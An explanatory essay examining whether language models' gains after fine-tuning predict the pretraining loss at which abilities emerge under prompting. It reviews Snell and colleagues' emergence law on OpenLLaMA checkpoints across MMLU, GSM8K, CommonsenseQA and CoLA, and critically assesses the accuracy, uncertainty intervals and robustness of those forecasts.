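# Does few-shot adaptation predict which abilities a model gains with further training?

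## The question and the terms it needs

Language models gain abilities unevenly as developers train them on more text or make them larger. Accuracy on some tasks climbs from the start, while on others several models in a row do no better than guessing before a stronger one succeeds. Researchers have therefore looked for signs in weaker models that predict what stronger ones will be able to do. One possible sign is success after adaptation, where the weaker model fails a task when a user poses it but succeeds after training on a modest number of examples.

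In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), for example, Snell, Wallace and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models, on MMLU, an exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They tested all three sizes of OpenLLaMA, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Given five solved questions followed by a new one, the 3-billion model did no better than guessing, which yields about 25%. After further training on MMLU questions, it scored above that level on other MMLU questions. Across the study's four tasks, a few hundred examples were often enough to produce such a rise, though the smallest training set for MMLU held about 880. By the end of their ordinary training, the 7- and 13-billion models did better than guessing when given only the five solved questions.

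The small model's success after extra training does not necessarily predict the larger models' success, even though both happened. The extra examples might have taught the small model something that ordinary training would never teach at any scale.

### Pretraining, prompting and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the long initial phase in which a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretraining loss measures the network's prediction error in nats. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in nine for the right token, and 1.8 nats to about one in six. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training,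 so a single run yields a series of models from weak to strong. The 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA checkpoints in the MMLU experiment date from between 42 billion and one trillion tokens of training.

"Further training" here means either more pretraining of the same model or the pretraining of a larger one. It excludes post-training, the later stages such as reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into a product. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides most of the justification for treating the two kinds of pretraining together. Du and colleagues pretrained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one fixed mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or the number of tokens they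 were trained on. Snell and colleagues saw the same pattern in OpenLLaMA, before and after training on the task itself. A half-trained large model and a fully trained small one can therefore have the same loss and similar scores. But losses are comparable only within a family of models that share a training corpus and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). On MMLU, the models of Du and colleagues began to score above chance at a loss of about 2.2 nats and OpenLLaMA at about 1.81, but this difference doesn't show which family is better.

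In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples in the model's input before the new question, and the model's weights don't change. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of one task. Adaptation is the broader term for any method that uses examples to fit a trained model to a task.

The term "few-shot" is ambiguous, because researchers use it both for putting a few examples in a prompt and for training on a small set of examples. The OpenLLaMA study involves both. It uses results from fine-tuning on a few hundred to several thousand examples to forecast performance with five to seven examples in the prompt and no change to the weights.

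The remaining term is emergence. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In few-shot prompting, this means performance is near random up to some scale and clearly better beyond it. They measured scale mainly by training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP scored no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored much higher. They also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. For example, OpenLLaMA's first checkpoint above guessing on MMLU took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a sixth of what the largest GPT-3 model had needed. Du and colleagues therefore restated the definition in terms of pretraining loss. The point of emergence is the loss at which performance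 on a task first rises above guessing, and a pre-emergence model is one that still performs no better than guessing when prompted.

### Three claims and what would refute them

The claim that adaptation predicts emergence can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. The weakest version is that, among tasks on which current models perform at chance, those on which fine-tuning improves performance are more likely to emerge later. A stronger version is that the response to fine-tuning indicates the loss at which a task will emerge. The strongest is that a task on which fine-tuning doesn't improve performance will not emerge soon.

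Any test of these claims sorts tasks into four groups:

| | Emerges within a stated range of further training | Does not emerge within that range |
|---|---|---|
| **Adaptable:** a pre-emergence model beats guessing after fine-tuning | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **Not adaptable:** the model still guesses after fine-tuning | Missed ability | Correct all-clear |

The likelihood claim is that a larger share of tasks emerge in the upper row than in the lower one. If eight out of ten adaptable tasks emerge, but eight out of ten resistant tasks do too, then adaptability carries no information about which tasks will emerge. Even a long list of correct warnings cannot establish the claim without the share for resistant tasks.

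Only the correct warnings matter for the timing claim, because only they have both a forecast and an actual point of emergence to compare. The claim fails if forecasts based on fine-tuning are no closer to the actual point than forecasts that ignore fine-tuning.

The all-clear claim requires the "missed ability" cell to be empty, but false alarms don't count against it. One well-documented case in which competent fine-tuning failed on a task and a prompt succeeded soon afterwards would refute it as a strict rule, and a handful of such cases would make it a poor rule of thumb.

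The table's two labels, "soon" and "adaptable", both need careful definition. "Soon" needs a fixed range, such as up to four times the compute of the strongest model available. Without one, a defender of the method can always excuse a false alarm by saying the ability has not appeared yet. Wei and colleagues suggest that some abilities may never appear, because the tasks are very unlike anything in the training data. "Adaptable" has to mean more than any gain from fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model can pick up the most common answers without learning the task. Snell and colleagues note that on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, a program that always gives the most frequent answer in the training data scores 2.6%. Conversely, a badly chosen learning rate could make a learnable task look resistant to fine-tuning, and chance differences between training runs could put a borderline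 task in the wrong column.

Snell and colleagues checked their forecasts on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). All four benchmarks belong in the "correct warning" cell, because the researchers picked tasks on which the larger open models had already emerged. That was sensible for testing the timing claim, which needs known answers, but it leaves the other two claims almost untested because they included no resistant tasks and no tasks that failed to emerge.

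### Whether the thresholds are an artefact of scoring

All of this assumes that there is a point of emergence to predict. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raises the best-known doubt about that assumption. It argues that many reported jumps come from scoring rules that give no partial credit.

Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises in even steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, exact-match accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden gain in ability, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Real tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede, but this simple model reproduces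 the shape of the published curves.

They then rescored the GPT-3 family's answers on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. Adding test problems also made the improvement smoother, even with the original scoring, because small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some claimed cases of emergence are mirages, but not that real emergence never happens.

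Sudden gains on MMLU and CommonsenseQA are harder to attribute to the choice of metric. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so errors do not compound over a long string. The scoring is abrupt only because the option with the highest probability gets all the credit. Snell and colleagues removed this abruptness by scoring the probability the model gave to the correct answer, but scores on both benchmarks still stayed flat and then rose.

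Du and colleagues found the same on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart. They also identified a weakness in the Brier score, one of the smooth scores used to argue against emergence. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model assigns to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a four-option exam whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts full confidence in option A scores 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither does better than chance, yet a series of models moving from the first pattern to the second would show smooth improvement. Du and colleagues therefore count only a score below 0.75 as progress, and by that standard the MMLU threshold remains.

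A broader comparison suggests that the answer depends on the task. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 models with a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option. This score made the curve for Persian question-answering smooth, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply past a threshold. Arithmetic therefore improves smoothly when measured by the number of wrong tokens but abruptly when measured by the probability of the correct option, so a continuous score does not guarantee a smooth curve.

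Wu and Lo also sorted the questions by difficulty. Below the threshold, results on the hard questions got worse with scale before they improved, while results on the easy ones improved and then slipped back. The two trends roughly cancelled, which left the average flat. One of the hard MMLU questions is about the direction in which heat *doesn't* flow. Smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of only 18%, which is below chance, and gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't".

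*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergence as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues object to the claim that abilities appear sharply, and much of the sharpness does come from the scoring, but a problem for forecasting fairly clearly remains. Du and colleagues report that MMLU accuracy stays at 25% until loss falls to a certain level, then climbs gradually. That change in slope is enough to make ordinary extrapolation fail. In many practical settings, the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters, because a program that almost runs is of little use.

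### Forecasting while every model still guesses

Once several models have passed the point of emergence, a forecaster can fit a curve to their scores and extend it, often accurately. Before that point, the scores differ only by noise. A series of scores around 25% is compatible with a threshold just ahead, one a hundred times further on, or none at all.

With free-form answers, a test set can also be too small to distinguish weak models. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so a model that can solve one such problem in ten thousand will most likely score zero, the same as a model that can solve none, even though the first may be much closer to success. Finer measures do not always make forecasting possible. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving while accuracy was near chance, but they could not predict from the loss when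 accuracy would begin to rise.

Expert judgement has not reliably predicted which abilities models will gain with scale either. The largest GPT-3 model, given one example in its prompt, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed fixing the problem with a differently built model of similar size. But more scale turned out to be enough. Google's PaLM, which did without those changes, later did better than guessing at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some eight times the compute of GPT-3.

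Fine-tuning can distinguish models that perform the same when prompted. Two checkpoints saved before an ability emerges may both score 25% on MMLU, but after fine-tuning on the same examples, the one with the lower pretraining loss tends to do better. The loss at which this improvement begins shifts with the number of examples. Snell and colleagues fitted a formula, which they call an emergence law, to that shift and used it to estimate the loss at which performance would begin to rise with prompting alone.

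## The fine-tuning experiment and the emergence law

For the measurements behind the emergence law, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned each of a series of OpenLLaMA checkpoints on the same examples of a task and noted the pretraining loss at which scores started to rise above guessing. They then repeated this with fewer examples. OpenLLaMA's developers had published the intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished models. According to OpenLM Research's project page, *OpenLLaMA*, the models copy LLaMA's architecture, context length, learning-rate schedule and optimizer. Only the training text differs, and it comes from RedPajama, a public reproduction of LLaMA's corpus.

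The forecasts used data only from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models showed where the thresholds actually were. Based on the prompted scores of all three sizes, the points of emergence ranged from 1.81 nats for MMLU to 1.98 nats for GSM8K. By this estimate, three of the 3-billion checkpoints had already passed the GSM8K threshold. They still solved fewer than 3% of the problems, so a forecaster without the larger models would have concluded that they were guessing.

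### Why the horizontal axis shows loss

Parameter count can't measure strength here, because the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints are all the same size, even though the last one used for MMLU had seen about 24 times as much text as the first. Training compute is a better measure but still imprecise. Du and colleagues point out that two models can use the same compute and end at different losses, depending on how the developer divides it between parameters and text. Pretraining loss puts all the checkpoints on one scale, so checkpoints from a single training run can take the place of a whole series of models.

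This only works if a checkpoint from the middle of a run behaves like a finished model with the same loss. It might not, because developers usually lower the learning rate as a run nears its end. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models to completion, and the scores fell largely on common curves, much as the scores of unfinished models had. But none of the 28 did clearly better than guessing on MMLU, GSM8K or their Chinese counterparts, so this comparison covers only tasks where scores improve from the start. For tasks where scores improve only past a threshold, the evidence is that unfinished checkpoints from models of different sizes score similarly at the same loss.

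Fine-tuning could also make models with the same pretraining loss score differently. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened because the models' architectures differed. OpenLLaMA's three sizes still matched at equal loss after Snell and colleagues fine-tuned them on the full training sets, but they share one architecture. The result doesn't show whether models with different architectures, or models trained by distillation (on another model's outputs), would also match.

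Later research supports the condition that the models must share their pretraining data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) adopt the working assumption that models with equal loss have equal capabilities. They cite earlier experiments to argue that this holds across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the data is fixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that validation loss and benchmark results follow a single curve across runs at several scales and with several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. It provides little evidence about thresholds, though, because accuracy on GSM8K was near random in those runs, and the study instead measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct solution.

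Two studies found that the relationship between validation loss and downstream performance varied with the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared models with the same architecture and tokenizer and found that the choice of pretraining corpus substantially affected how validation loss translates into loss on test tasks. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), models with the same validation loss performed differently on downstream tasks, and two model series trained on different data mixtures got different scores for the same compute.

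The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different mixture of data, which added filtered web pages and computer code to RedPajama. Snell and colleagues plotted both versions against their loss on C4, a public collection of web text. The second version began to beat guessing on MMLU at a loss of about 2.32 nats, while the first had to reach about 2.23. Snell and colleagues read this as a sign that the newer data is better. The second version also has its own tokenizer, and if the C4 loss is an average over tokens, some of the gap could come from how the tokenizers split the text. Either way, an emergence law fitted to models trained on one corpus cannot be carried over to models trained on another.

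### The tasks and the training sets

The experiment needed many training examples, but MMLU has very few. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, provided five example questions per subject, 1,540 validation questions and 14,079 test questions. Snell and colleagues therefore trained on the test questions and measured accuracy on the validation questions. With 1,540 four-option questions, the score from random guessing varies by about one percentage point either way, which limits how precisely anyone can identify where accuracy rises above chance.

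GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, each with a step-by-step solution (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). The OpenLLaMA models learned to write the steps before the answer. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2% of the test problems, compared with 20.6% with the steps. A researcher who left out the steps could easily have concluded that a model didn't respond to fine-tuning.

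CommonsenseQA's official split has 9,741 training questions, according to *Learning Contextualized Knowledge Structures for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020). Guessing gets 20% of the questions right, according to the benchmark's own paper, *CommonsenseQA* (2018). CoLA's score is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, so guessing scores zero.

For each task, the researchers fine-tuned every chosen checkpoint on the full training set and on random subsets of various sizes. They drew two subsets of each size because results from a small sample can vary with the examples drawn. The example counts below are calculated from the subset fractions and dataset sizes, and the number of runs is calculated from the experimental design.

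| Task | 3-billion checkpoints | Full training set | Smallest subset | Fine-tuning runs | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6 | 14,079 | about 880 | 78 | 5 |
| GSM8K | 8 | about 7,500 | about 230 | 104 | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9 | 9,741 | about 300 | 153 | 7 |
| CoLA | 9 | whole training split | 1/128 of it | 189 | 5 |

The number of checkpoints differs by task because some tasks needed earlier ones. The researchers began with the same six for every task, the earliest from 42 billion tokens into pretraining. On three tasks, fine-tuning on the full training set lifted even the earliest checkpoint well above guessing, so the flat part of the curve was not visible. For those tasks, they added earlier checkpoints, back to 21 billion tokens for GSM8K and 10 billion for the other two.

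Each run updated all of the model's weights. The researchers chose the learning rate, batch size and warm-up length with a small search, and used a tenth of the training data to decide when to stop. On some of CoLA's smaller subsets, the validation loss began to worsen while the score was still improving, so they stopped those runs according to the score instead. Otherwise, some of the smallest subsets, which the method relies on heavily, would have looked less effective than they were.

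### How fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

Under both prompting and fine-tuning, scores stay flat while the loss is high, then rise. After fine-tuning, the rise starts at a higher loss, which means in a weaker model. This first of the study's two findings held on MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA with the full training sets.

The other finding is that the point of emergence shifts further toward earlier checkpoints as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. On CoLA, fine-tuning on the whole training set shifted it past the earliest checkpoint in the experiment, which had been trained on only 10 billion tokens, so no flat stretch remained. With smaller subsets, the point of emergence was visible again.

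The subset runs used only the 3-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether the model sizes agree after fine-tuning on small training sets. It is reasonable to assume they do, because the sizes agree closely both without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on the full training sets.

Fine-tuning also lifts the flat part of the curve a little, probably because the model learns which answers are common, and the formula has to allow for this.

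Snell and colleagues do not claim to know why the corner moves, and forecasting requires only that it move regularly enough to extrapolate. The corner moved about as far when they restricted fine-tuning to very small (low-rank) changes in the weights, but hardly at all under prefix tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged, so changing the weights may be necessary.

### Building the law

The first ingredient is a formula for one curve, with the number of examples held fixed:

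performance = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*L* is the checkpoint's pretraining loss and *E* is the point of emergence. While *L* is above *E*, the difference is negative, so the maximum is zero and performance stays at the floor *B*. Once *L* falls below *E*, performance rises linearly, by *A* for every nat of further reduction in loss. Machine-learning researchers call this shape a ReLU. Earlier work had found that an exponential curve describes benchmark scores well, but an exponential has no corner to mark where improvement begins. Snell and colleagues cared more about locating that point than about how high scores go afterwards. Because a straight line cannot keep rising on a test with a maximum score, the formula is unsuitable for predicting how good a much stronger model will be.

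The emergence law itself describes how the corner moves with *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, *C* is the point of emergence for a single example. The constant *k* sets how strongly additional examples raise that point, and the exponent *α* sets the curvature. If *α* is 1, every doubling of the examples moves the point of emergence by the same amount. If *α* is larger, later doublings move it more than earlier ones. The researchers chose this formula empirically. They also tried a power of *D* itself, without the logarithm, but it generally forecast worse.

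No experiment observes *E* directly. What each run yields is a loss, a number of examples and a score. One could estimate a separate corner for each number of examples and then draw a curve through the corners, but with six to nine checkpoints per curve each estimate would be rough. Snell and colleagues put the second formula inside the first instead:

performance = *A* · max(*k* · (log *D*)^*α* + *C* − *L*, 0) + *B*

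The fit estimates the five remaining constants from all of a task's runs together, minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It first evaluates a coarse grid of nearly four million combinations, then runs a standard optimisation routine from each of the best 100,000 and keeps the best result. Using many starting points is prudent because the fitted line has a bend. When a trial value of *E* lies below every checkpoint's loss, small changes to *E* don't affect the predictions, so the routine has no slope to follow when adjusting it.

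The joint fit uses the same *A* and *B* for every number of examples, so the curves for 900 and 14,000 examples can differ only by a horizontal shift. If a larger training set also made the curve steeper, some of that added steepness would wrongly appear in the fit as part of the shift.

The researchers also included the prompted scores of the 3-billion checkpoints. These are all at the level of guessing, which shows that the checkpoints have not yet reached the loss at which prompting begins to work. To combine these scores with the fine-tuned ones, the researchers added a constant, Δ, to the predicted score of every fine-tuned run to account for the slight rise in the floor. Including the prompted scores in this way improved the forecasts only marginally.

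To forecast emergence for prompting, one sets *D* in the fitted law to *D*₀, the number of examples in the prompt (five for MMLU). This is the least obvious step in the method, because fine-tuning on five examples changes the model's weights, unlike putting them in a prompt, and there is no theoretical reason why the two should have the same point of emergence. Even the number of examples in the prompt seems to matter little, since going from none to five on MMLU had no meaningful effect on the threshold. The step is best understood as a rule for where to stop extrapolating. The researchers also tried setting *D* to one and to twice the number in the prompt. Accuracy hardly suffered within a reasonable range, though *D*₀ generally did best.

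The rule has to be judged by its results, which were fairly good on these four benchmarks. Its forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the observed points, with compute leads of roughly two to four times. Snell and colleagues then applied the law to APPS, a set of hard programming problems. A later study, *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, applied it to SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software.

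### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the fit for a four-option exam gives *k* = 0.02, *α* = 1.5 and *C* = 1.80. For five examples, the natural logarithm is 1.61. Raising this to the power *α* gives 2.04, and multiplying by *k* gives 0.04. Adding *C* puts the point of emergence at about 1.84 nats. The same steps give about 2.11 nats for 500 examples and 2.36 for 10,000.

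Suppose also that the floor *B* is 25% and the slope *A* is 60 percentage points per nat, and ignore the small rise in the floor after fine-tuning. The law then implies these accuracies:

| Pretraining loss | Prompted with 5 examples | Fine-tuned on 500 | Fine-tuned on 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2.2 | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| 2.0 | 25% | 32% | 47% |
| 1.8 | 27% | 44% | 59% |

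Suppose the checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 is the strongest available and the bottom row is a future model. With prompting alone, all three available checkpoints guess, so their scores don't show which is closest to success. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, their scores differ. After fine-tuning on 500, only the strongest scores above the floor, so the corner for 500 examples is between 2.0 and 2.2. The other runs help estimate the slope, which narrows this range. The strongest checkpoint's score of 32% is seven points above the floor, so at 60 points per nat, the corner is about 0.11 nats above that checkpoint's loss, at 2.11.

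A curve fitted to the corners for several training-set sizes shows how *E* falls as the training set shrinks, and it can extend to five examples. It predicts that a model from this family will start to beat guessing under prompting once its loss drops below 1.84. A developer can then use an ordinary scaling law, which relates loss to the size of a training run, to convert this loss into a parameter count or an amount of compute.

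### Why the smallest training sets matter most

The forecast is for far fewer examples than the smallest training sets contain. On MMLU, the training sets range from 14,079 examples down to about 880, a factor of 16, and the forecast extrapolates from there to five examples, a further factor of about 176. The extrapolation is smaller on GSM8K, where the training sets span a factor of 32 and the forecast extends a further factor of about 39.

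Over such a distance, two laws that are nearly identical over the range of the data can give different forecasts. For example, suppose a rival to the invented law has an *α* of 1, so that *E* is a straight line in the logarithm of *D*, and its other constants make the two laws match exactly at 500 and at 10,000 examples. Between those points they never differ by more than about 0.006 nats, which at the invented slope is less than half a percentage point of accuracy. With roughly 1,500 test questions, that difference is too small to distinguish from noise. At five examples, however, the rival puts the point of emergence at 1.73 nats instead of 1.84. This gap of 0.11 nats is larger than the error that Snell and colleagues accept in a successful forecast.

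Smaller training sets can help settle which law is right. At 100 examples the two laws already differ by 0.02 nats, or about 1.3 points of accuracy, which repeated runs could begin to detect. Larger training sets cannot settle the question because both laws pass through the same points at those sizes.

A useful subset can only be so small. In the example, the strongest checkpoint has a loss of 2.0, and under the law the point of emergence is at 2.0 for about 104 examples. With 50 examples, every checkpoint would still score at chance, and the researcher would learn only that the point of emergence is below 2.0. The most informative training sets are therefore those just large enough to raise the strongest available checkpoint above chance. To find them, Snell and colleagues halved the training set repeatedly until the effect faded, then added more sizes near that point. A stronger checkpoint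 lets the researcher use smaller subsets, which is one reason forecasts should get easier as models approach the threshold.

The fit also gives these runs extra weight, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. On MMLU, one run with 880 examples counts as much as 16 runs with the full set.

Small subsets matter most on some tasks but not all. When the researchers left out the three smallest sizes, the forecasts for CommonsenseQA and CoLA failed badly, but those for MMLU and GSM8K stayed accurate. On MMLU, removing the two largest sizes hurt the forecasts instead. This is probably because MMLU's subsets cover the narrowest range of the four tasks, so dropping either end leaves little data for estimating the curvature.

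### Estimating the uncertainty

Quite different constants can fit the data about equally well, so a single best forecast doesn't show how uncertain the point of emergence is. Snell and colleagues therefore also estimated a probability distribution for that point by posterior sampling. A program moves through possible values of the constants and records 100,000 combinations, including those that fit the scores well more often than those that fit badly. The method gives all values equal probability before taking the data into account. Each recorded combination implies a point of emergence at *D*₀, and the middle 90% of these points form the reported interval.

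The interval's width depends on how severely the program penalises a poor fit. A setting called the temperature controls this penalty, and raising it weakens the penalty and widens the interval. In a standard analysis, the noise in the measurements would determine the penalty. Here the sampler was unstable without adjustment, so the researchers tried seven temperatures, from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁹, and kept the highest at which the distribution still centred on the best fit. Choosing the highest is cautious because it gives a wider interval, but the width then depends partly on the tuning, which makes the percentages less reliable than they look.

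As a cross-check, they used the bootstrap, refitting the law to 1,000 random resamples of the data and measuring the spread of the results. They judged the two methods broadly similar. That is fair for MMLU, where the 90% intervals are 0.04 and 0.05 nats wide. On GSM8K, however, the sampled interval is 0.19 nats wide and the bootstrap interval only 0.06, and most of the extra width is on the side of later emergence.

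## How accurate the forecasts were and how far ahead they reached

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the observed point of emergence. All four forecasts passed.

| Task | Forecast (nats) | Observed (nats) | Error | Sampled 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813 to 2.003 |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825 to 1.869 |
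| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781 to 1.843 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712 to 1.804 |

The CoLA forecast was too late. The other three were slightly early, placing the threshold at a higher loss than the models actually had to reach.

### How demanding the 0.1-nat standard is

Meta's LLaMA 2 models can be used to convert the tolerance into training compute, because Meta trained all of them on the same two trillion tokens. Snell and colleagues read their losses off a published graph as 1.75 nats for the model with 7 billion parameters, 1.675 for 13 billion, 1.575 for 34 billion and 1.5 for 70 billion. Going from 34 to 70 billion parameters roughly doubles the training compute and lowers the loss by 0.075 nats, so a forecast could be wrong by more than a factor of two in compute and still count as a success. At the rates at which LLaMA 2's loss falls with compute, the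 MMLU error equals a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 in compute and the CoLA error about 1.7 to 1.9. The conversion is rough because OpenLLaMA was trained on a different corpus.

The tolerance also looks generous next to the observed points, which all lie between 1.814 and 1.984 nats. Guessing 1.90 for every task, without any fine-tuning, would have passed all four times, with an average error of 0.078 nats against 0.033 for the emergence law. Nobody could have known in advance to pick 1.90, but a forecaster could have simply predicted that each ability would appear just after the strongest checkpoint. That checkpoint had passed the GSM8K threshold but not CoLA's, so its loss was between 1.833 and 1.984. That prediction would have missed the three tasks other than GSM8K by at most 0.17 nats, and perhaps by much less. Snell and colleagues compared versions of their own law with one another but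 not with a simple forecast like this, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from fine-tuning.

The law correctly put GSM8K well ahead of the other three tasks, which is the best sign that fine-tuning contributes something. It put those three in the reverse of their actual order, but their observed points are within 0.02 nats of each other, so the order means little.

### Whether the intervals were reliable

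The intervals did worse than the point forecasts. Two of the four observed values, those for MMLU and CoLA, lie outside both the sampled 90% intervals and the bootstrap intervals (1.818 to 1.871 for MMLU and 1.738 to 1.798 for CoLA). MMLU emerged later than its interval predicted and CoLA earlier, which suggests that the intervals are too narrow rather than biased in one direction.

Four tasks are too few to show whether the intervals are calibrated. If the intervals were correct and the tasks independent, two or more misses would still happen about 5% of the time. The observed points are also estimates, and Snell and colleagues give no uncertainty for them. An error in the observed point could easily explain the 0.011-nat miss on MMLU, but less easily the 0.029-nat miss on CoLA. On GSM8K, the sampled interval contains the observed point but, oddly, not the best forecast, which lies just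 above its upper end. These results don't support Snell and colleagues' description of the distributions as calibrated, so it would be safer to plan for a wider range than such a forecast gives.

### How far ahead the forecasts reached

To measure the compute lead, the researchers withheld the latest 3-billion-parameter checkpoints one at a time and refitted the law to the rest. For the earliest forecast that succeeded, they compared the training compute of the strongest checkpoint used with that of the first model to pass the threshold. On MMLU, the forecast succeeded using models trained with about 10²² FLOP, while the first model to pass the threshold took about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The table gives the errors in nats, and an error above 0.1 counts as a failure.

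| Latest checkpoints withheld | MMLU | GSM8K | CoLA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.110 | 2.217 | 0.616 |
| 4 | 2.308 | 0.044 | 1.039 | 0.581 |
| **Reported compute lead** | 4.3 times | 3.9 times | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |

MMLU shows the clearest pattern. Its forecast error grows slowly as the number of checkpoints falls to three, the minimum for locating a corner. With two checkpoints the forecast fails, and its error is larger than the loss the law was meant to predict.

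The evidence for the GSM8K lead is weaker than it looks. The reported lead comes from withholding four checkpoints, which gives an error of 0.044. Withholding only the three that had already passed the threshold gives an error of 0.110, a narrow failure, so Snell and colleagues' statement that the law forecasts accurately without those three holds only when a fourth is also withheld. They attribute the failure to noise, which is plausible, but noise can also produce a success. If only the unbroken run of successes before that failure counted, the lead would fall to about 1.3 times, and the fit would still include a checkpoint already past the threshold.

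The CommonsenseQA forecast had the smallest error of the four when every checkpoint was included, but without the final checkpoint its error was 0.985 nats, about four times the whole difference in loss between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models. Snell and colleagues don't say whether the forecast was too early or too late. It was almost certainly too late, at a loss of about 0.84, because the fit includes prompted scores showing that the checkpoints were still scoring at chance. A developer would have concluded that the ability was far out of reach when a model with less than two and a half times the compute was about to show it. The developer could not have noticed the mistake from the sampled distribution either, since its errors ranged from 0.858 to 1.800 nats.

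Snell and colleagues contrast their leads with the roughly thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on abilities that were already improving, and say that high-stakes uses may need advance notice of that order. The two aren't quite comparable, because a forecaster can extrapolate from scores that are already rising. A thousandfold lead also isn't typical of forecasts for tasks that have already emerged. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), notes that OpenAI did not disclose its method. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which covers five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, says that the scaling of downstream abilities is still hard to predict. MMLU and CommonsenseQA are both multiple-choice tests.

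### How much the forecasts depended on the data

Snell and colleagues also refitted the law after removing other parts of the data. They had drawn two random subsets of each size, so they could test each draw alone. All four forecasts succeeded with only the second draw, but three failed with only the first, with errors of 0.179 nats on CoLA, 0.244 on MMLU and 1.557 on CommonsenseQA. A team that did half as many fine-tuning runs would therefore have got a good forecast or a useless one depending on which examples it drew.

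The choice of checkpoints mattered in the same way. On CommonsenseQA, fitting to alternate checkpoints from the last six gave an error of 0.037 nats with one set of three and 1.663 nats with the other. When leaving out subset sizes caused a failure, the errors were similarly large, at 0.988 nats on CommonsenseQA, 1.513 on CoLA and 1.017 on MMLU.

Across these refits and the ones with late checkpoints withheld, the law's forecasts stayed within 0.1 nats in 16 of 18 cases on GSM8K, 12 of 17 on MMLU, 9 of 18 on CoLA and 8 of 18 on CommonsenseQA. Every refit had less data than the main fit, and many overlap, so these counts aren't success rates for the method as its designers used it. But they suggest that the 0.003 error on CommonsenseQA was partly luck, since the task with the most accurate forecast was also the one where refits most often missed by more than 0.1 nats.

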